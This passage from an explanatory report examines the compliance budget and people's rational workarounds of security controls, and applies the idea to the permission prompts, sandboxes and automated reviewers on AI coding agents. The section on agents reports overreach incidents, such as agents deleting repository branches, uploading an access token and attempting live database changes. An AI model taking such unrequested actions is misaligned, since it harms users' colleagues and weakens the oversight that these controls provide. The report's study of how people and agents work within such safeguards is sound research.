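# Compliance budgets and users' rational rejection of costly security measures

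## Why people bypass security measures

People often bypass security measures, both at work and at home. They write passwords on paper, click past warnings and send restricted files through private email. Computer security researchers have studied this behaviour since the late 1990s, and two ideas have shaped much of their work. One is the compliance budget, a limit on how much effort a person will give to security. The other is an argument by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research that ignoring much security advice is rational because the effort of following it outweighs the harm it prevents. Both ideas came from research on passwords and warnings. They are now also relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. People have begun to bypass the restrictions on these agents too.

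Two invented cases show the pattern.

An employee at an insurance company has to present last quarter's claims at four o'clock. The spreadsheet is in a folder she cannot open. She could request access with a form, but an answer takes two working days. A colleague who has access emails her a copy, and she gives the presentation.

A developer asks an AI agent to fix a failing test in his company's billing software and sets it to ask for permission before it acts. It asks before running the test, installing a library, editing a configuration file, and running the test again. By the twentieth request, he is saying yes without reading. Later he turns the requests off, and the agent finishes the job while he answers his mail.

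The presentation and the repaired test are primary tasks, meaning the work a person is trying to get done. Security is secondary to that work. The locked folder and the agent's questions are security measures, meaning any rules, advice or technical controls intended to reduce the risk of harm. Neither person set out to defeat security. Emailing the copy and switching off the questions are workarounds, which are ways of finishing the primary task that avoid a security measure.

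If the emailed spreadsheet leaks, the customers whose claims it lists suffer most, and nobody consulted them. If the unsupervised agent deletes a shared database table, the developer's colleagues lose the week's work. Economists call a cost or benefit of a choice an externality when it falls on someone other than the person choosing. People who set security rules also impose externalities on employees. Whoever decided that access requests may take two days does not have to face the meeting without the figures.

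### Three explanations and their remedies

The oldest explanation is that people are lazy and do the minimum even though they know what they should do. If that is right, the remedy is discipline, through reminders, tests, and penalties for those who fail the tests. A second explanation is that people don't understand the threats, or that the tools are too hard to use, and its proponents recommend training and better design. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) described both views and added his own, that people weigh the effort against the likely benefit and decide it isn't worth it. On that view, the designer has to reduce the effort the measure takes, make it protect against something that actually happens to people, or withdraw it.

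These explanations overlap. A tool that is hard to use is also costly, so evidence of bad design supports the cost explanation as much as the design one. Separating the two requires imagining a person who understands the risk perfectly and has a well-made tool. She would comply if ignorance and bad design were the only problems, but she may still decline if cost is the problem, because even a well-made tool takes time and the harm it prevents may be rare. For example, the insurance employee might know all about data leaks and have a clear access form, but she still wouldn't have the figures at four o'clock.

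Penalties can work on employees who weigh costs and benefits as well as on those who are lazy. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020) describes a version of rational choice theory in which an employee's attitude depends on the benefits of complying, the cost of complying and the cost of not complying. A penalty raises the last of these. If employees are merely lazy, however, a stricter rule does not reduce compliance, whereas if they are weighing costs and benefits, each stricter rule raises the cost of complying, and the company needs a heavier penalty to get the same behaviour as before.

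### Adams and Sasse's password study

The research began with the cost of resetting forgotten passwords, which was escalating at the British telecoms company BT in the 1990s, according to *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, lecture slides by Angela Sasse of University College London. Infosecurity Magazine's *Are Humans the Weakest Link in the Security Chain?* reports that BT's accountants pushed for a study, and that the group that commissioned it wanted to know why "these stupid users" could not remember their passwords.

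In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) investigated why people bypass security measures. They collected 139 replies to a web questionnaire, about half from employees of a technology company, Organization A, and the rest from people in organisations around the world. They then interviewed 30 users in depth at Organization A and at a construction company, Organization B. They kept the interviews loosely structured so that people could raise problems the researchers hadn't anticipated.

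The first problem was workload. People had many passwords, and the rules made them change each one often. Half of the respondents said they wrote passwords down in some form, and the other half left the question blank. One employee blamed the rule on changing passwords: "I was forced into changing it every month". Others tried to comply by numbering a single word (name1, name2, name3), but this made the passwords harder to remember because similar items interfere with one another in memory. People who can't recall which number is current end up writing the password down.

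The rules also clashed with how people worked. Organization A gave each person an individual password even for teamwork, for which staff thought shared passwords made more sense. In Organization B, the department wanted group passwords on things like personal email, and staff flatly refused. Adams and Sasse noticed that people who had to get around one rule that seemed senseless thought less of the other rules as well.

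Many users also knew little about security. One employee thought a stranger was unlikely to guess his wife's maiden name, though names are among the weakest passwords. Security departments contributed to this ignorance by following a military doctrine of telling users only what they needed to know. They asked users to design strong passwords without explaining how attackers break weak ones. Organization A justified individual passwords partly as a way to record who did what, but most users had never considered that anyone might track them. The one user who had considered it used other people's passwords for certain transactions, so that if anything went wrong "they get it in the neck, not you". This user deliberately created an externality by shifting the risk to others, and training would not have prevented it.

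Most users in Adams and Sasse's study cared about security where they could see a need for it. In Organization B, where the threats were obvious to everyone, people took exemplary care of their own passwords. These findings are evidence against the idea that users bypass security because they are lazy. Adams and Sasse instead described a vicious circle, in which the security department believes that users are careless and introduces stricter mechanisms. These demand more effort, so users get around them, and the department takes this as proof of carelessness.

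Adams and Sasse relied on what people said about their own habits, and about half of the questionnaire replies came from one company. They conclude that forced password changes lower an organisation's security overall, but they did not count break-ins; they inferred the harm, plausibly, from the workarounds people reported. Their account of why people wrote passwords down is better supported, because those people gave the reasons themselves.

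Organization A acted on the findings by running a program that tried to crack its employees' passwords and giving constructive advice to anyone whose password was cracked. It also decided to introduce single sign-on, one login for many systems, for staff with many passwords, and its security and human-factors groups began designing such mechanisms together. Outside the company, the paper became a founding text of research on usable security, which has had its own annual symposium since 2005. In *Protect what people value*, Sasse (2017) lists among the things the field knows that heavy workload and conflict with primary tasks lead to non-compliance.

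Practice changed less. In the earlier slides, Sasse complained that designers were putting better interfaces on the same controls when they should have re-examined the controls themselves. Bentham's Gaze's *Still treating users as the enemy*, whose title refers to Adams and Sasse's 1999 paper, similarly complains that shaming staff who click on their company's test phishing emails makes them less likely to report a real attack. Herley thought Adams and Sasse had drawn the wrong lesson about education, and that the security community needed it more than users did.

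### How people restrict an AI agent

The best-documented restrictions apply to coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These agents work on the developer's machine, often with the developer's access to files, servers and accounts, so their mistakes can affect anything the developer can access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some mistakes from the company's internal log: an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and another attempted changes to a live database. These are cases of overreach, in which an agent does something outside what the user asked for, and the agent was usually trying to help.

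The simplest safeguard is the approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed action. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that in Manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most file edits, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network connections. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that Codex and another agent, Copilot CLI, let users approve a single action or give approval that lasts for the session or longer, so they need not keep answering the same question.

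When a user permanently approves a class of agent actions, the approval is stored as an allow rule, which lets those actions run without asking. How much the rule permits depends on its wording. A rule for the single command that runs a project's tests permits little, while a rule for every command that begins with "python" permits nearly everything, since a Python program can do almost anything the user can. Deny rules forbid a class of actions outright.

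A sandbox is an isolated workspace whose limits the operating system enforces while a command runs, whatever the agent tries to do. By default, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can write to the project folder, a temporary folder, and any folders the user has added. Because of these limits, Anthropic can let sandboxed commands run without prompts. Some tools don't work inside the sandbox, though. When a command fails there, Claude Code may propose running it again outside, which brings the prompt back in Manual mode, but a stricter setting forbids the retry. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, while Codex starts with its sandbox on and network access off. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the sandbox determines what the agent can do and the approval policy determines when it must ask.

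With automated review, a model decides in the user's place whether to allow or block an agent's proposed actions. Easy cases skip this review. Claude Code allows reads and most edits inside the project, and sends most other actions to the reviewing model. That model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's own commentary so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Codex reviews only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with a snapshot from inside OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue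 in 4 of those cases, and stopped and asked the user in the other 3.

Anthropic made automated review the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026, and newer versions start with it on every plan. The developer in the invented case would now see the prompts that wore him out only if he opted into them.

He would also have to choose bypass mode, which lets an agent act without approval prompts. In Claude Code, this mode also skips the automated review, but deny rules still apply, and a few drastic commands, such as deleting the user's home folder, still trigger a prompt by default. The equivalent setting in Codex removes both the prompts and the sandbox. Anthropic advises using bypass mode only inside an isolated machine or container where the agent can do no damage.

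### Friction and blocks

The developer could have finished his task within the rules. The agent would have repaired the test after he answered a few dozen more prompts, which would have taken perhaps ten minutes. Restrictions like these prompts, which add effort to the primary task, are friction. The insurance employee could not have had the figures by four o'clock without breaking the rules, however hard she worked. A restriction that makes the task impossible within the rules is a block.

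Sasse's slides class both friction and blocks as disruptive security, mechanisms that "prevent/delay" the primary task, but the two leave users with different choices. Designers can reduce friction, and users can decide to put up with it. Users can't get past a block by tolerating more effort or delay, so they have to give up, wait for someone to change the rule, or find a workaround. A friendlier error message doesn't change those options.

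Whether a restriction slows work or blocks it depends on the circumstances. The two-day form would have been mere friction if the meeting had been a week away. For an agent, much depends on whether someone is there to approve its actions. When Claude Code runs unattended in Manual mode, it refuses any action that needs approval unless the user has arranged the approval beforehand. A rule that requires one keystroke from the developer in the afternoon can therefore stop the whole job at night. A single control can also both slow and block work. The network policy in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* lets the agent reach expected sites, requires approval for unfamiliar ones and blocks those the company does not want it to reach.

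Blocking an agent's action does not always block its task. When the reviewer in Codex refuses an action, the agent goes on to find an acceptable solution in more than half of cases, Trębacz and colleagues report, so the user may never notice the refusal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also describes "hard denies", actions the reviewer should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A developer who still wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command himself, so the denial stops the agent but only adds friction for him.

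## The compliance budget model

An employee can refuse a security rule that takes only one minute because she is already following all the others. Adams and Sasse had seen something similar with passwords, and Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) extended the idea to security as a whole in *The Compliance Budget*. They proposed that passwords, encryption, training and all other security demands draw on the same limited supply of effort, the compliance budget. When it runs out, the employee has reached the compliance threshold, and she refuses further demands or finds ways round them. They wanted companies to manage this budget as they would manage money, because staff compliance limits what any security measure can achieve.

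The researchers interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations and asked why they did or didn't comply with security policies. The most important factors were the personal costs and benefits to the employee, including expected costs, and what the employee thought the organisation stood to gain or lose. According to Sasse's later slides, the model also drew on interviews with security managers, and the researchers worked out costs and benefits for individual tasks such as installing software patches.

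Interviews with seventeen people can show what kinds of reasons employees have, but not how common each reason is, and results from two large companies are weak evidence about small firms or hospitals. Employees who have broken a rule also have a motive to blame their workload in an interview. A bigger problem is that interviews can't measure how much effort people spend on security in a day or identify the threshold at which they give up. The interviews are therefore decent evidence for the list of costs, but weaker evidence for a fixed supply of effort that runs out, which is an inference from what people said.

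### What an employee counts

The costs include physical effort (typing a long password), mental effort (remembering it), and interference with the primary task. In slides on the model, Sasse splits this interference into failure, delay and restart costs. Roughly, a failure cost arises when the measure stops the work, as when a system locks someone out, a delay cost is the wait, and a restart cost is the trouble of finding one's place again. Employees also count risks to themselves, such as missing a productivity target or being punished, and they weigh all of these by how likely they think each is.

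Some costs of complying come from other people. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, a doctoral thesis that Sasse supervised, Kirlappos (2016) repeats a classification by Weirich that includes losing colleagues' trust and the embarrassment of looking paranoid or unhelpful. The colleague who emailed the insurance employee her spreadsheet would have faced both by refusing, and no system log would have recorded either.

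The benefits tend to be smaller. The employee avoids a penalty, if anyone is checking, and may feel she has done right by a company she cares about. The company avoids financial loss and damage to its reputation, but she gets little of that benefit herself, and her performance review usually depends on her output. *Current topics of interdisciplinary cooperation between engineering and human sciences* describes a survey of 200 German employees by Gerber, Mayer and colleagues, in which people whose companies rewarded productivity goals tended to report less compliance with security. Compliance was self-reported, and companies that pay for output may differ in other ways. Still, the result is what one would expect if employees give up more by spending time on security when their bonuses depend on output.

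Sasse's slides also state that perceived cost matters more than measurable cost. This makes sense because an employee has to decide whether to comply based on the cost she expects. A log might show that changing a password took four minutes, but not that it interrupted her mid-sentence or that last month's new password failed to reach her phone. *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (2020), a post on the blog Bentham's Gaze, describes employees who judge costs and gains quickly, by rules of thumb, and settle for a choice that seems good enough.

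A manager can therefore reach different conclusions from measured and perceived costs. Sasse's slides list 30 minutes a day spent logging in and two hours a month spent updating passwords. Over twenty working days the logins take ten hours, so a manager who measured only time would start there. But the slides also mention having to create four passwords a year for systems that people open once or twice a year. That takes hardly any time, but an employee might well resent it more than the daily login, since she has to create passwords more often than she uses the system. The perceived burden also varies between people and over time, a point from the original research that Pelican Crossing's *Human factors* (2009), a column on security fatigue, highlighted.

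### The threshold as an inequality

Kirlappos describes the resources people have for compliance as "both cumulative and limited". The demands of unrelated security measures add up, and there is a limit to the total people can meet.

This can be written as an inequality, which is this report's own formulation and not one that Beautement and colleagues should answer for. Let B be the employee's budget for a day, in minutes of felt effort. Let S be what she has already spent that day on security, c the cost she perceives in the next demand, and b the benefit she perceives in it, counting any penalty she avoids and any satisfaction in protecting the company. She complies when

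S + c ≤ B + b

and if she does comply, c joins S before the next demand arrives.

At the start of the day S is zero, and she will accept a demand that takes more effort than it is worth to her, as long as the difference fits within B. The budget is in effect goodwill, the effort she will give the employer for nothing. Once S reaches B, she has no goodwill left and will comply only when the direct benefit to her at least matches the effort (c no greater than b). Real people presumably change less abruptly, and someone near her limit may comply carelessly for a while before she stops complying altogether.

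The budget B also changes. Kirlappos notes that people under a tight deadline will put up with less inconvenience from security measures, and gives the example of someone who needs information urgently and uses a personal machine to get around the company's website filter.

Employees who pass the threshold do not necessarily break the rules. Sasse's slides list some longer-term effects of the burden: employees stop answering email from home, do without a company laptop, avoid working with outside organisations, or leave. A compliance audit would find no problem with an employee who gives up her laptop because logging in is too tiresome, even though she now does less work.

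### A day at the insurance company

Suppose the insurance employee has a budget of 30 minutes of felt effort. Replacing her expired password uses 10. The company wants her to finish an online training module, which uses 12 because she has to do it between phone calls. Her computer locks three times while she is away from her desk, and each new login uses 2. Late in the afternoon she has to send a file of claims to an outside lawyer, and the email system prompts her to look up the recipient and confirm the address. That takes 4, and she thinks it is worth about 1 to her. She sees no personal benefit in the other demands.

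| Demand, in order | S before | S + c | B + b | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New password | 0 | 10 | 30 | Yes |
| Training module | 10 | 22 | 30 | Yes |
| Three logins | 22 | 28 | 30 | Yes |
| Confirm the recipient | 28 | 32 | 31 | No |

So she sends the file from her private email, which has no such check. The check she avoided would have taken much less effort than the password or the training, and was probably more useful than either, since it stops customers' medical details from reaching a stranger. She values it at 1 because most of that benefit is an externality that goes to the customers.

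If the lawyer's request arrives first thing in the morning instead, she confirms the address without much thought (4 against 31), changes the password, does the training and logs in twice, which brings her to 30 minutes. A third login would take her to 32, so she leaves a video playing to keep the screen from locking. The company makes the same 32 minutes of demands on the same person in both versions, but in one a claims file ends up in a private mailbox, and in the other a screen stays unlocked.

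The number of demands matters as much as their order. On a day with no other security tasks, she would confirm seven recipients and refuse the eighth, even though the eighth check takes no more effort than the first and protects just as much. A team that tests the check on a quiet day, with one file per person, will be misled because everybody will comply. The password and training teams could get equally good results from their own fair trials, and the four measures would still fail when combined.

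### Exhaustion, habituation and rejection on the merits

If a manager knows only that the employee skipped the check, her behavior has at least three possible explanations. The employee may have run out of goodwill, which is the budget explanation. She may have decided that the check is a waste of time under any circumstances. Or she may have seen the same dialog so often that she has gradually stopped taking it in, which is called habituation.

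Moving the check to a quiet morning helps show whether she rejects it on its merits. If she refuses it even then, with none of her budget used, she objects to the check itself, which means c exceeds b by more than the whole budget. Taking away other demands won't change her mind, but a less demanding check or a convincing reason for it might.

If the budget is the problem, her refusal depends on demands unrelated to the check. The company could test this by canceling the password change for a random half of its staff and measuring how often people complete the recipient check. A rise in that half would be hard to explain in any other way, since the check and its merits would not have changed. An exhausted employee can also say what the dialog required her to do and why she ignored it.

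A habituated employee often clicks "confirm" without looking at the address, and the log records her as compliant. Cancelling the password change wouldn't make her check the address. Changing the dialog's appearance might, at least for a time, but an exhausted employee would read the new dialog and still refuse. Experiments with repeated prompts, discussed later, test habituated users' inattention directly.

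The three can be present at once, and habituation can even help preserve the compliance budget. Clicking through a confirmation without reading it takes an employee almost no effort, so she can do it all day without reaching her threshold. A company that measures compliance by counting clicks would rate hers as excellent even though she has stopped checking anything.

### Can anyone measure the budget?

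The main objection to the model is that nobody can observe the compliance budget, B. If we infer that the employee had budget left whenever she confirms the recipient and had run out whenever she doesn't, the model fits anything she might do.

The worked example shows how serious this problem is. Suppose a deadline cuts her budget from 30 to 20. She changes the password, which uses 10, and refuses the training because it would bring her total to 22. She then logs in three times, which brings the total to 16, and confirms the recipient, which brings it to 20. She complies on the harder day with a check she refused on the easier one, because skipping the training left room for it. Someone who can choose B afterwards can explain her behavior on both days, and on most other days too.

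The model can predict behaviour only if costs are measured before the employee decides. Sasse's slides describe laboratory studies, then in progress, that used a modified NASA TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task was. The studies aimed to find an "operating point" between ease of use and resistance to attack, before a measure becomes so laborious that people turn to insecure behaviour. Such a rating would supply c independently of what the person later did, which is half of what the model needs.

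Murray and Malone (2020), in *Costs and benefits of authentication advice*, estimated costs without asking users. They collected 276 pieces of advice on passwords and similar matters from 21 sources, reduced these to 79 statements, and rated each statement against nine kinds of cost, such as the user's time or the risk of forgetting. They noted whether each cost was minor or substantial, and whether it arose once, at every login or periodically. A manager can use these ratings to judge roughly which advice is burdensome before anyone has refused it. However, the ratings are two researchers' judgements and don't measure time in minutes, and they can't be added up to give a budget for one person's day.

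Diary studies come closer to measuring the total. For *The Great Authentication Fatigue* (2014), Sasse, Steves and colleagues had 23 employees of a US government organisation write down every time they authenticated (proved who they were to a system) over 24 hours. One of the questions listed in the study's official report, *Authentication Diary Study* by Steves, Chisnell and colleagues (2014), is how people add up the cumulative cost of authenticating many times a day, which is the sum that S stands for. In *A Study of Authentication in Daily Life*, Mare, Baker and Gummeson gave 26 people a wearable diary and counted authentications for doors and cars as well as computers. On average, a quarter of their participants' authentications used a physical token such as a car key. Few people would call unlocking a car a burden, so the number of authentications is a poor measure of felt effort. A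 one-day diary also doesn't show how much more a person would have put up with before she stopped complying.

D'Arcy, Herath and Shoss (2014), in *Understanding Employee Responses to Stressful Information Security Requirements*, surveyed 539 employees about stress from security requirements, which they divided into overload, complexity and uncertainty. Employees under more of this stress were more likely to justify violations to themselves, and those who did so were more prone to deliberate violations. But these comparisons are between different people, and worse jobs or employers could explain both the stress and the violations.

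Following the same people over time avoids some of these problems. D'Arcy and Teh (2019), in *Predicting employee information security policy compliance on a daily basis*, used experience sampling with 138 professionals and found that security stress was associated with frustration and fatigue, which were in turn associated with making excuses for breaking the rules. In *Understanding the dynamic and episodic nature of technostressors*, 188 professionals answered questions three times a day for two weeks. When technology overloaded them or intruded on their lives, they were more likely to misuse computers that day as a way of coping with exhaustion. This is about as close as the evidence comes to showing a limit that people reach within a day. However, the overload came from technology in general, which suggests that security may share a budget with everything else that wears people out at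 work.

None of this research fixed a person's budget in advance and then predicted the demand at which she would stop complying, so the model's claim about an exact threshold remains untested and the objection stands. The model also predicts that adding a burden will lower compliance with unrelated measures and that removing one will raise it. A company could show either prediction to be false without knowing B.

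A company that ran such a trial would still have to rule out another explanation. Adams and Sasse saw one senseless rule make users lose respect for the others, which is also a spillover between measures but has little to do with effort. The frustration and excuses that D'Arcy and Teh found fit this loss of respect about as well as they fit a budget. To separate the two explanations, one could compare a laborious but obviously sensible demand with a quick but absurd one. The laborious demand should reduce compliance with other measures more if the cause is limited effort, while the absurd one should do so if the cause is lost respect. The evidence here doesn't settle which does more harm in ordinary offices.

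### What managers can change

Managers can lower c, raise b, or decide which demands get to draw on the budget.

Lowering the cost is the most dependable of these, because it works even on people who don't care about security. Many systems lock an account after three wrong passwords. Murray and Malone cite research by Brostoff and Sasse, who found that this limit unfairly locks out 31% of users, compared with 10% when the limit is ten attempts. Managers can also make the secure option the default so that, as *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) suggests, insecure behavior takes more time or effort than secure behavior. *Mitigating the Security Intention-Behavior Gap* proposes that people who sincerely intend to be secure often fail because of the effort required when they have to act. If so, a company gains more from making the secure action easier than from giving employees another talk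 about security.

Managers can reduce some of the effort of compliance without changing the technology. The Bentham's Gaze post says employees often have to find time for security training themselves and then justify it to their managers and colleagues. It recommends that the security team negotiate paid working time for training with human resources. The insurance employee's module would then no longer compete with her phone calls, and much of the 12 minutes of effort she perceives would disappear, even though the module would be no shorter.

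Kirlappos reports that Beautement and colleagues identified four influences on the benefit side, besides the design of the measure itself: a workplace culture that values security, awareness of the risks, monitoring, and sanctions that people see enforced. Awareness training also uses up some of the compliance budget it is meant to extend, a complaint Kirlappos makes about generic material unrelated to a person's job. In the worked example, the module keeps the employee doing the recipient check only if it persuades her that the check is worth 2 to her instead of 1. Monitoring and sanctions raise b more directly, but Kirlappos found in the earlier research only a small improvement in compliance when detection was likely, along with high costs and employees who felt less trusted.

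A company can partly decide which demands come first by choosing when to make them. It can keep training out of the last week of the quarter, but it can't choose when a lawyer asks for a file. Removing a demand is more reliable than moving it. Murray and Malone warn that advice that takes a lot of effort but has little effect uses up the budget and displaces better advice, and forced password changes are an obvious candidate for removal. Of the twelve pieces of advice they found on changing passwords regularly, eight were in favour and four against. Without the expired password, the insurance employee's security tasks take 22 minutes that day, and she confirms the recipient with plenty of her budget left.

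For that to happen, someone has to know the total. Murray and Malone found that organisations bear fewer of the costs of these policies than users do, so the department that adds a demand may barely notice it. The Bentham's Gaze post suggests documenting employees' "security diet", meaning how they use their time for security. The post describes research by Demjaha, Parkin and Pym, whose paper *The boundedly rational employee* sets out a four-stage plan for security managers. The first stage is to capture what people do now, before anyone adapts it.

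British government guidance has moved in this direction. The 2015 password guidance put more weight on what users can manage and discouraged the three-attempt limit. University College London's *Human-centred security policy*, written to demonstrate the influence of the university's own research, includes testimony from the National Cyber Security Centre that the compliance budget was part of the evidence its staff used. The centre's head later explained why it had changed the old password rules by citing Sasse's calculation that following them was like memorising a new 600-digit number every month.

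## How employees get around controls that block their work

Some employees break a security rule because it blocks their work altogether. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *“Comply or Die” Is Dead*, distinguished this from two other situations, in which employees could comply but doing so took too much effort or seemed pointless. They drew on a survey of 1,256 employees and 126 interviews in the American and British parts of a large energy company, which had publicly assured staff that there would be no reprisals. Most interviewees said they broke security rules in their daily work.

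### Three reasons for breaking a rule

The clearest examples of controls that took too much time or effort involved USB drives and passwords. The company issued encrypted drives, but 53% of employees had used their own unencrypted ones to pass sensitive data to colleagues because it was quicker. Half had shared passwords with colleagues who needed a system for their work but lacked permission to use it, because changing permissions "would take ages". They expected their colleagues to do the same for them.

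These percentages are imprecise because they come from a small sample. In his later thesis on the same company, Kirlappos reports that they represent 16 and 15 people out of 30 interviews, which he picked at random for a first analysis. The true share among all the people interviewed could easily be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

Other employees could have complied but saw no reason to. They rarely considered that a drive from home might carry malicious software into the company. They thought that deleting a file destroyed it, although the right program can often recover it. They also thought that a Windows password would protect the files on a stolen laptop. One man wanted a spreadsheet macro (a small program that runs inside a spreadsheet) from a website that was blocked at work, so he downloaded it at home. When the company's email system rejected the file, he brought it in on an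 unencrypted drive. He had done some research and was fairly sure the macro was safe.

Training can correct beliefs like these, but Kirlappos and colleagues found that knowing and correctly understanding a policy did little to motivate people. When asked what they would do if they saw a colleague or visitor clearly break the rules, employees most often chose to report their suspicions and take no direct action.

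In the third situation, employees said they couldn't comply at all. Their space on the network was full, the encrypted drives were too small for the files, or they had more passwords than anyone could remember. So they copied files to their laptops, used larger unencrypted drives and wrote the passwords down. Most of them knew this was riskier and felt that the company had left them no choice.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether complying with a control is impossible or only takes a lot of effort. One employee with a full network drive phoned for more space, was given 500 megabytes, and had to phone again every month. A busier colleague might have said this procedure was impossible to follow.

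### When willingness does not help

The researchers based their survey on conflicts that employees had described in the interviews. In one scenario, a team has to share a large set of files before a deadline, but some members can't open them because the permissions are wrong, and everyone knows that setting up access takes about a week. Respondents ranked four workarounds, all against policy, by how likely they would be to use them and rated how serious a breach each one was.

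The largest share of respondents (32.6%) chose to email the whole restricted archive to the group's mailing list. The same respondents rated this option's severity at 4 out of 5, the second highest of the four options, so ignorance of the risk can't explain the choice. In their written comments, most described the consequences of missing the deadline as certain and severe, and the harm from breaking the rule as only possible.

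The thesis gives a different figure for what appears to be the same scenario. Of the 877 people who answered it, 412 (47%) chose to email the archive. Since 412 is about a third of 1,256, the earlier percentage may be a share of everyone surveyed, including people who never saw this scenario. Another 30% chose to copy the files to a disc, 15% to move them to an unrestricted folder, and 8% to borrow a colleague's login. Nobody could choose to wait for access and deliver the work late, so the answers show which violation people prefer but can't be used to estimate how many would commit one.

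Kirlappos and colleagues discuss this scenario under excessive cost, presumably because the team could have waited. But if the work is due before access arrives, the control blocks it, and an employee with her whole compliance budget left can't get the files any sooner than one who used hers up hours ago. With a slow encrypted drive, an employee might still put up with the delay if she had faced fewer security demands that morning.

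The remedies therefore differ. Training or a penalty may persuade the employee with the slow drive to comply. If it persuades the one without access, she misses her deadline and the company loses the work. One team at the energy company needed information that only a colleague on long-term sick leave could reach, and without it a £6 million contract would not have gone ahead. They got the information anyway, and one of them told the interviewer that they "knew the risks". An awareness course probably would not have changed that decision, and senior managers probably would not have wanted it to.

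A quick, legitimate way to get temporary access would have helped. Many employees said that such routes had existed until the company outsourced its IT services. For his thesis, Kirlappos also studied a second company, where access was quicker to set up. In 82 interviews there, 43 people said that this reduced the need to share passwords, and 38 said that a password manager reduced the need to write them down. But 52 said that the password manager didn't work with every system, so they still wrote passwords down. The two companies differed in other ways too, but by these employees' own accounts, they complied more where compliance was possible.

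### How managers become complicit

Line managers at the energy company decided what each member of their team could see, advised staff on security, and answered for the team's output. Some of them told the researchers that it was common and acceptable for people new to a project to use someone else's login until their own access came through. One new team member used other people's logins for about four months and was about to leave when he finally got his own access.

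A manager in this position sees every day that compliance leaves someone unable to start work, while the risk from a shared password falls mostly on the wider company and its customers. Three managers who were interviewed had received no security training, so they may not have known how large that risk was. One said the practices he recommended were his own beliefs and did not come from the company.

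The company's written policy also left room for password sharing. It prohibited employees from using another person's password unless "explicitly authorised to do so", without naming anyone who could authorise it. An employee who had shared a password with a senior manager said that staff always discussed departures from the policy with their seniors, who accepted them because the policy didn't fit the business's needs.

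Employees concluded that the company would rather have them break the rules than let work stop, and survey respondents with managerial responsibility gave similar answers. Kirlappos and colleagues call such organisations complicit in their employees' violations. These organisations set high targets for both output and security, reward only output, and leave employees to resolve any conflict. The complicity can be unwitting. A security department can write a strict policy while a line manager tells a new colleague whose password to use, with both acting in good faith.

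Companies seldom punish people for breaking their rules, which makes it harder to believe that the rules are serious. Kirlappos and colleagues give a reason in a footnote about another company that one of them had studied. That company publicly declared that breaking any of its main security rules was grounds for instant dismissal, but enforcing this would have meant dismissing half its workforce every month.

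No employer can punish everyone who gets around a security control. Employees can see this from their colleagues, so they expect a penalty close to zero. A company could punish a few people as an example, but they would reasonably ask why it had picked them when everyone on the team did the same, often on a manager's advice.

Enforcement has some effect when complying takes little effort. In the thesis, 31 of 118 people said that checks such as inspections for papers left on desks made them behave more securely, and some of those who refused to share passwords did so because they feared getting into trouble. Colleagues can enforce easy rules with even less effort. One employee learned to lock his screen because a teammate would turn the display upside down if he didn't. Another remembered a boss who left his computer unlocked and returned to find that his own superior had started typing a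 resignation letter for him. A little embarrassment is enough to get people to lock their screens because it takes only a couple of keystrokes, but it doesn't help when someone lacks access to a folder.

### Shadow security

In 2014, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse published a second analysis of the energy company, based on 118 interviews. They had noticed that many employees who broke a rule then protected the information in their own way. They used the term "shadow security" for the unofficial protections that employees use in place of official ones they find unworkable. In the interviews, 108 people said they took active steps to protect the information they handled.

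The table sets out four of these practices, with what each one plausibly guarded against and what it left exposed.

| Obstacle | What employees did | Risk reduced | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted drive missing or slow | Used an ordinary drive and deleted the file afterwards | A colleague later opening the file by chance | Recovery of the deleted file, loss of the drive in transit, malicious software from home |
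| Too many passwords | Wrote them down and locked the list away | A passer-by reading the list | One theft exposes every account |
| Slow access requests | Shared a login only with colleagues who needed it | Access by outsiders | No reliable record of who did what |
| Slow or failing network connection | Kept copies of current files on a laptop | Losing access during an outage | Theft of the laptop, loss of files without a backup |

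Employees protected themselves well enough against threats they could picture, such as a nosy colleague or a stranger in the office. They did worse when judging the threat took technical knowledge. For example, an employee who deletes a file from an ordinary drive wrongly believes she has dealt with the problem, so she may put more sensitive files on the drive next time.

Some protections failed for simpler reasons. One man kept his list of passwords locked in his desk, probably together with his laptop, and admitted this was "probably not too clever". Another borrowed a colleague's encrypted drive and found its password on a sticky note kept with it, a lapse that a security department would miss if it only counted encrypted drives.

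Many workarounds protected nothing. Of the 118 people, 53 had found that security measures blocked their work, and 43 said they had responded with unofficial methods. When the email filter stopped a document, one of them asked the sender to change the file's extension so that the filter would treat it as a different type of file and let it in. This bypassed the filter without putting any other protection in its place. Not every workaround counts as shadow security, so the use of workarounds doesn't show that employees are managing the risks themselves.

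Teams develop these habits out of sight of the security department, so the habits vary from one team to the next. A new employee learns whatever her colleagues do, which one person described as "not policy, my own best practice". Some people had tried to report problems to the company, and 8 felt that nobody took notice. One had complained about memory sticks and a contractor who was given a laptop that still held a director's files.

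The researchers recommend that security staff study these practices to find out which official measures don't work. This seems right, since a locked list of passwords is a good sign that employees need single sign-on. Similarly, when a developer loosens an agent's settings for one folder, security staff can see where the prompts got in his way. The researchers also argue that shadow security is better than no protection. That is probably true of the locked list, but they didn't measure whether any of the practices prevented a leak.

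### How common the workarounds are, and how harmful

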